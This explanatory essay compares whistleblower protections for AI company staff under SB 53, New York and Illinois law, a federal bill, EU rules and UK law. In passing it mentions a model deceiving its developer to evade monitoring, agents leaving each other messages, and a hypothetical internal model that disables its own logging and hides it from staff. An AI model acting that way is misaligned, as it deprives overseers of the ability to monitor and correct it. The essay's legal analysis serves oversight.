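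In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) says the complaint alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. A securities rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report a possible violation to the commission. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, tells employers that the commission has since given less priority to enforcing the rule, but warns that a later administration could still act.

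### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. An evaluator who finds that a model is hard to control may have no illegal act to report, which was one of the complaints in the Right to Warn letter. Wilson and colleagues point out that Congress has passed protections for workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety, but not in AI. In 44 states an employer may not fire someone for reasons that violate public policy, but courts have required whistleblowers who rely on this rule to identify a specific violation.

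One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body.

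Employees can sometimes present a safety concern as a financial one. The complaint against OpenAI argued that a company misleads investors if it breaks its public promises about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this approach, staff at a company that promised nothing would have nothing to report. The approach may work better at Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor or to the government. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believed that the prospectus misled investors about a test result could probably rely on the act.

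### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 was the first state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either of two things, or make her sign away the right to report them:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.
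- The company has violated the transparency rules in the same law.

A covered employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The list does not include journalists.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address such incidents. Luskin is right that the definition excludes most non-specialists, such as account managers and payroll clerks.

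Many security staff probably qualify, because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are security problems. One occurs when someone steals or tampers with model weights and this leads to death, injury or loss of property. The other occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Luskin's list of incidents leaves out the deceptive model, although this is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm to have happened.

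To report a danger under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Luskin considers this threshold too high and expects companies to exploit it in court. For example, an employee who saw OpenAI's agents leaving each other messages in June 2026 could hardly have known whether this would ever lead to harm on that scale.

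Reports of a violation have no such threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a broken promise without estimating how many people might die. But a vague promise is hard to break. Bullock and Arnold (2025) had warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that if whistleblower protection depends on breaches of company policy, companies have a reason to write weaker policies.

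Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. They may therefore not see a report for up to three months, which is a long time if the model is already running inside the company.

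If a covered employee sues over retaliation under SB 53, she must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This burden on the company matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. SB 53 would help an employee in this kind of dispute, but it probably would not help her, since it covers only catastrophic risks and violations of its own rules. Luskin notes that the law mentions legal fees and court orders but not back pay or damages.

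### One finding, three employees

Suppose a San Francisco company uses a model internally, and the model switches off part of its own logging and hides this from the staff. The company promised in a published framework to suspend internal use after such a discovery, but a vice-president keeps the model running because a deadline is close. A safety evaluator, the security engineer who maintains the logs, and a salesperson copied in by mistake all read the incident report, which records his decision.

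SB 53 leaves in force an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects all employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or to the right people inside the company.

| Employee | Reports that the model is dangerous | Reports that the company broke its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | SB 53 applies if she has reasonable cause to think the danger is catastrophic | Both laws apply |
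| Security engineer | SB 53 probably applies, on the same condition | Section 1102.5 applies, and probably SB 53 as well |
| Salesperson | Neither law applies | Section 1102.5 applies |

All three are safest if they report the broken promise. The salesperson can recognise it only if she has read the framework and understood that a gap in the logs is the kind of event it describes. The company must inform covered employees of their rights under SB 53, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing each year, but it has no such duty to her. If she writes to the Attorney General only that the model frightens her, neither law would stop the company from firing her.

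Whether SB 53 covers the engineer depends on her job. Keeping the logs reliable is a way of managing the risk that a model will deceive its monitors, so she has a good claim to be a covered employee. A guard at the entrance to the data centre could argue that he manages the risk of theft, but SB 53 does not define "responsible", so the company could argue that he is not covered.

Neither law protects an employee for simply warning her colleagues. SB 53 protects the evaluator if she takes the finding to someone with authority to correct the problem, which might include the engineer, but it does not protect her for also telling the product team that uses the model. Federal labour law lets most employees discuss their working conditions, but it is unclear whether a danger to the public counts as one.

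### New York, Illinois and Congress

The salesperson would be better protected in the company's New York office. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever their job. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, appears to have no whistleblower provisions of its own, but section 740 makes them less necessary.

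Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among the states, but Bullock and Arnold quote a similar rule from Illinois's general whistleblower law, which covers good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. So two people with the same job title can read the same test result and have different rights if one lives in Chicago and the other in San Francisco.

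A proposed federal law would remove much of this difference. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The salesperson in San Francisco would then have legal protection for reporting the danger itself.

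Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always needs to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change probably doesn't end the proposal's chances, since Democrats co-sponsored the bill, but someone would have to introduce it again.

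Congress could also weaken the protection that employees already have. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that a bipartisan House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of the package's sponsors hoped for a floor vote in December. The original draft included its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on which provisions survived.

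Even a good law can be slow to help whistleblowers. Aviation workers have had federal protection since 2000, but Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation into Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint took nearly four years. They want AI employees to be able to go to court if officials have not decided a complaint within 180 days, a period in which an AI company can release several new models.

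### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group than SB 53, including employees in any job, contractors, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee can usually report to an authority without first reporting to the company. The directive can also protect an employee who goes to the press, for example when earlier reports have brought no proper response within the time allowed, or when she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

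An employee must still have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law, but the AI Act brings more kinds of danger under that law. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and keep the models secure. In November 2025 the EU launched an online tool through which people can securely report concerns to its AI Office, which enforces these duties. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but European law would probably not protect her from being fired.

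The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does more than any of these laws to inform ordinary staff. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs of one listed in the code include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions about risk, and the company reminding workers every year of its whistleblower policy. Another sign is that staff report in anonymous surveys that they understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

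These are signs that a company is keeping a general promise. They are not separate duties, so a company could skip the surveys and still argue that its culture was healthy. If a company did ask its sales and security staff these questions, it would have much of the evidence about non-specialists that outsiders lack. None of the signatories appears to have published survey results.

Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters rely on an older British law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The Act protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, as long as they reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. A DeepMind accountant in London therefore has stronger protection for reporting a dangerous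 model than an OpenAI accountant in San Francisco.

### Company policies and the staff who might use them

In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing groups and academics asked six AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so. AIWI also wanted companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. That seems a strange response to a request for a whistleblowing policy, though AIWI had also campaigned among the company's employees.

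OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer found it very general, with little detail on how the company would protect someone who used it. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior managers without anyone's approval, which seems to be in tension with that arrangement. Both may be accurate, but an employee with a complaint about an executive would want to know who reads it first.

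Anthropic was the second major AI company to announce that it would publish a policy, and no scandal had prompted it to do so. The rules it updated in March 2026 concern breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They might not cover a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy does not address, although an employee could still raise it with their manager. OpenAI then revised its own policy in 2026. The Information judged in a headline that OpenAI had outdone Anthropic, and suggested in the article that other companies might feel pressure to follow.

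Some insiders did not know what procedures their company offered. One told AIWI that he was poorly informed and felt uncomfortable asking. Wilson and colleagues quote several more anonymous employees from AIWI's research. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another had not known of any way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have broken his confidentiality agreement. He may have been wrong, since American law voids many such restrictions when an employee reports a crime or a securities violation, but a mistaken belief can still keep someone quiet. A third thought an anonymous talk with a journalist might work best for urgent concerns.

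A few quotations can't show how common these views are, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried about retaliation than their colleagues. AIWI has also collected 22 cases from AI and other technology companies. In all six cases with a named whistleblower, that person tried internal channels first. The other 16 reached the public through journalists within about a year. AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, so they do not show what usually happens after someone complains.

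Employees who leak information anonymously may later be identified. According to one of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles containing leaked information to compare with these records and identify which employees had seen that information. AIWI took the case from press reports and did not ask the company about it. If the reports are accurate, security staff, who are among the people who most need to hear about a dangerous model, also help to find leakers, so a worried colleague might avoid telling them anything.

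Employers' lawyers give advice that would reduce some of this fear. Debevoise tells companies to investigate even vague or angry complaints, answer quickly, protect the anonymity of people who report, and train managers. It also suggests explaining the costs and competing priorities behind a decision, because a whistleblower may have a valid concern but lack the context. A company that follows this advice would tell its staff more about risk, though only the staff who complain.

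### The trade-secret objection

The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that employees could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, endorse one such law, SB 53. Transformer reports that executives also fear staff would feel free to publish whatever they liked and the company would become unmanageable.

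Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of danger is often not a trade secret, even if the method behind it is. When an employee needs secret details to prove her point, she can give them to officials, who would not use them to build a competing product. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require employers to disclose trade secrets to accident investigators, but allow employers to demand confidentiality agreements. SB 53 similarly exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law.

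They also found few cases in which whistleblowers had damaged a company by revealing its secrets. At Theranos, which claimed to have invented a new blood test, the secret was that the technology did not work. The small number of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threat of a lawsuit may have stopped people from revealing more. The finding also comes from advocates of a new law, one of whom founded AIWI.

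The objection is strongest against disclosure to the press, where a competitor can read whatever the employee reveals, and much weaker against reports to officials, although officials can leak too. Current law reflects this difference in part. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend this protection to reports of serious dangers that are legal. Until it does, an evaluator who reports such a danger would be wise to leave out how the company trained the model. She can still write that the model switched off its logs, when it did so, and who decided to keep it running.
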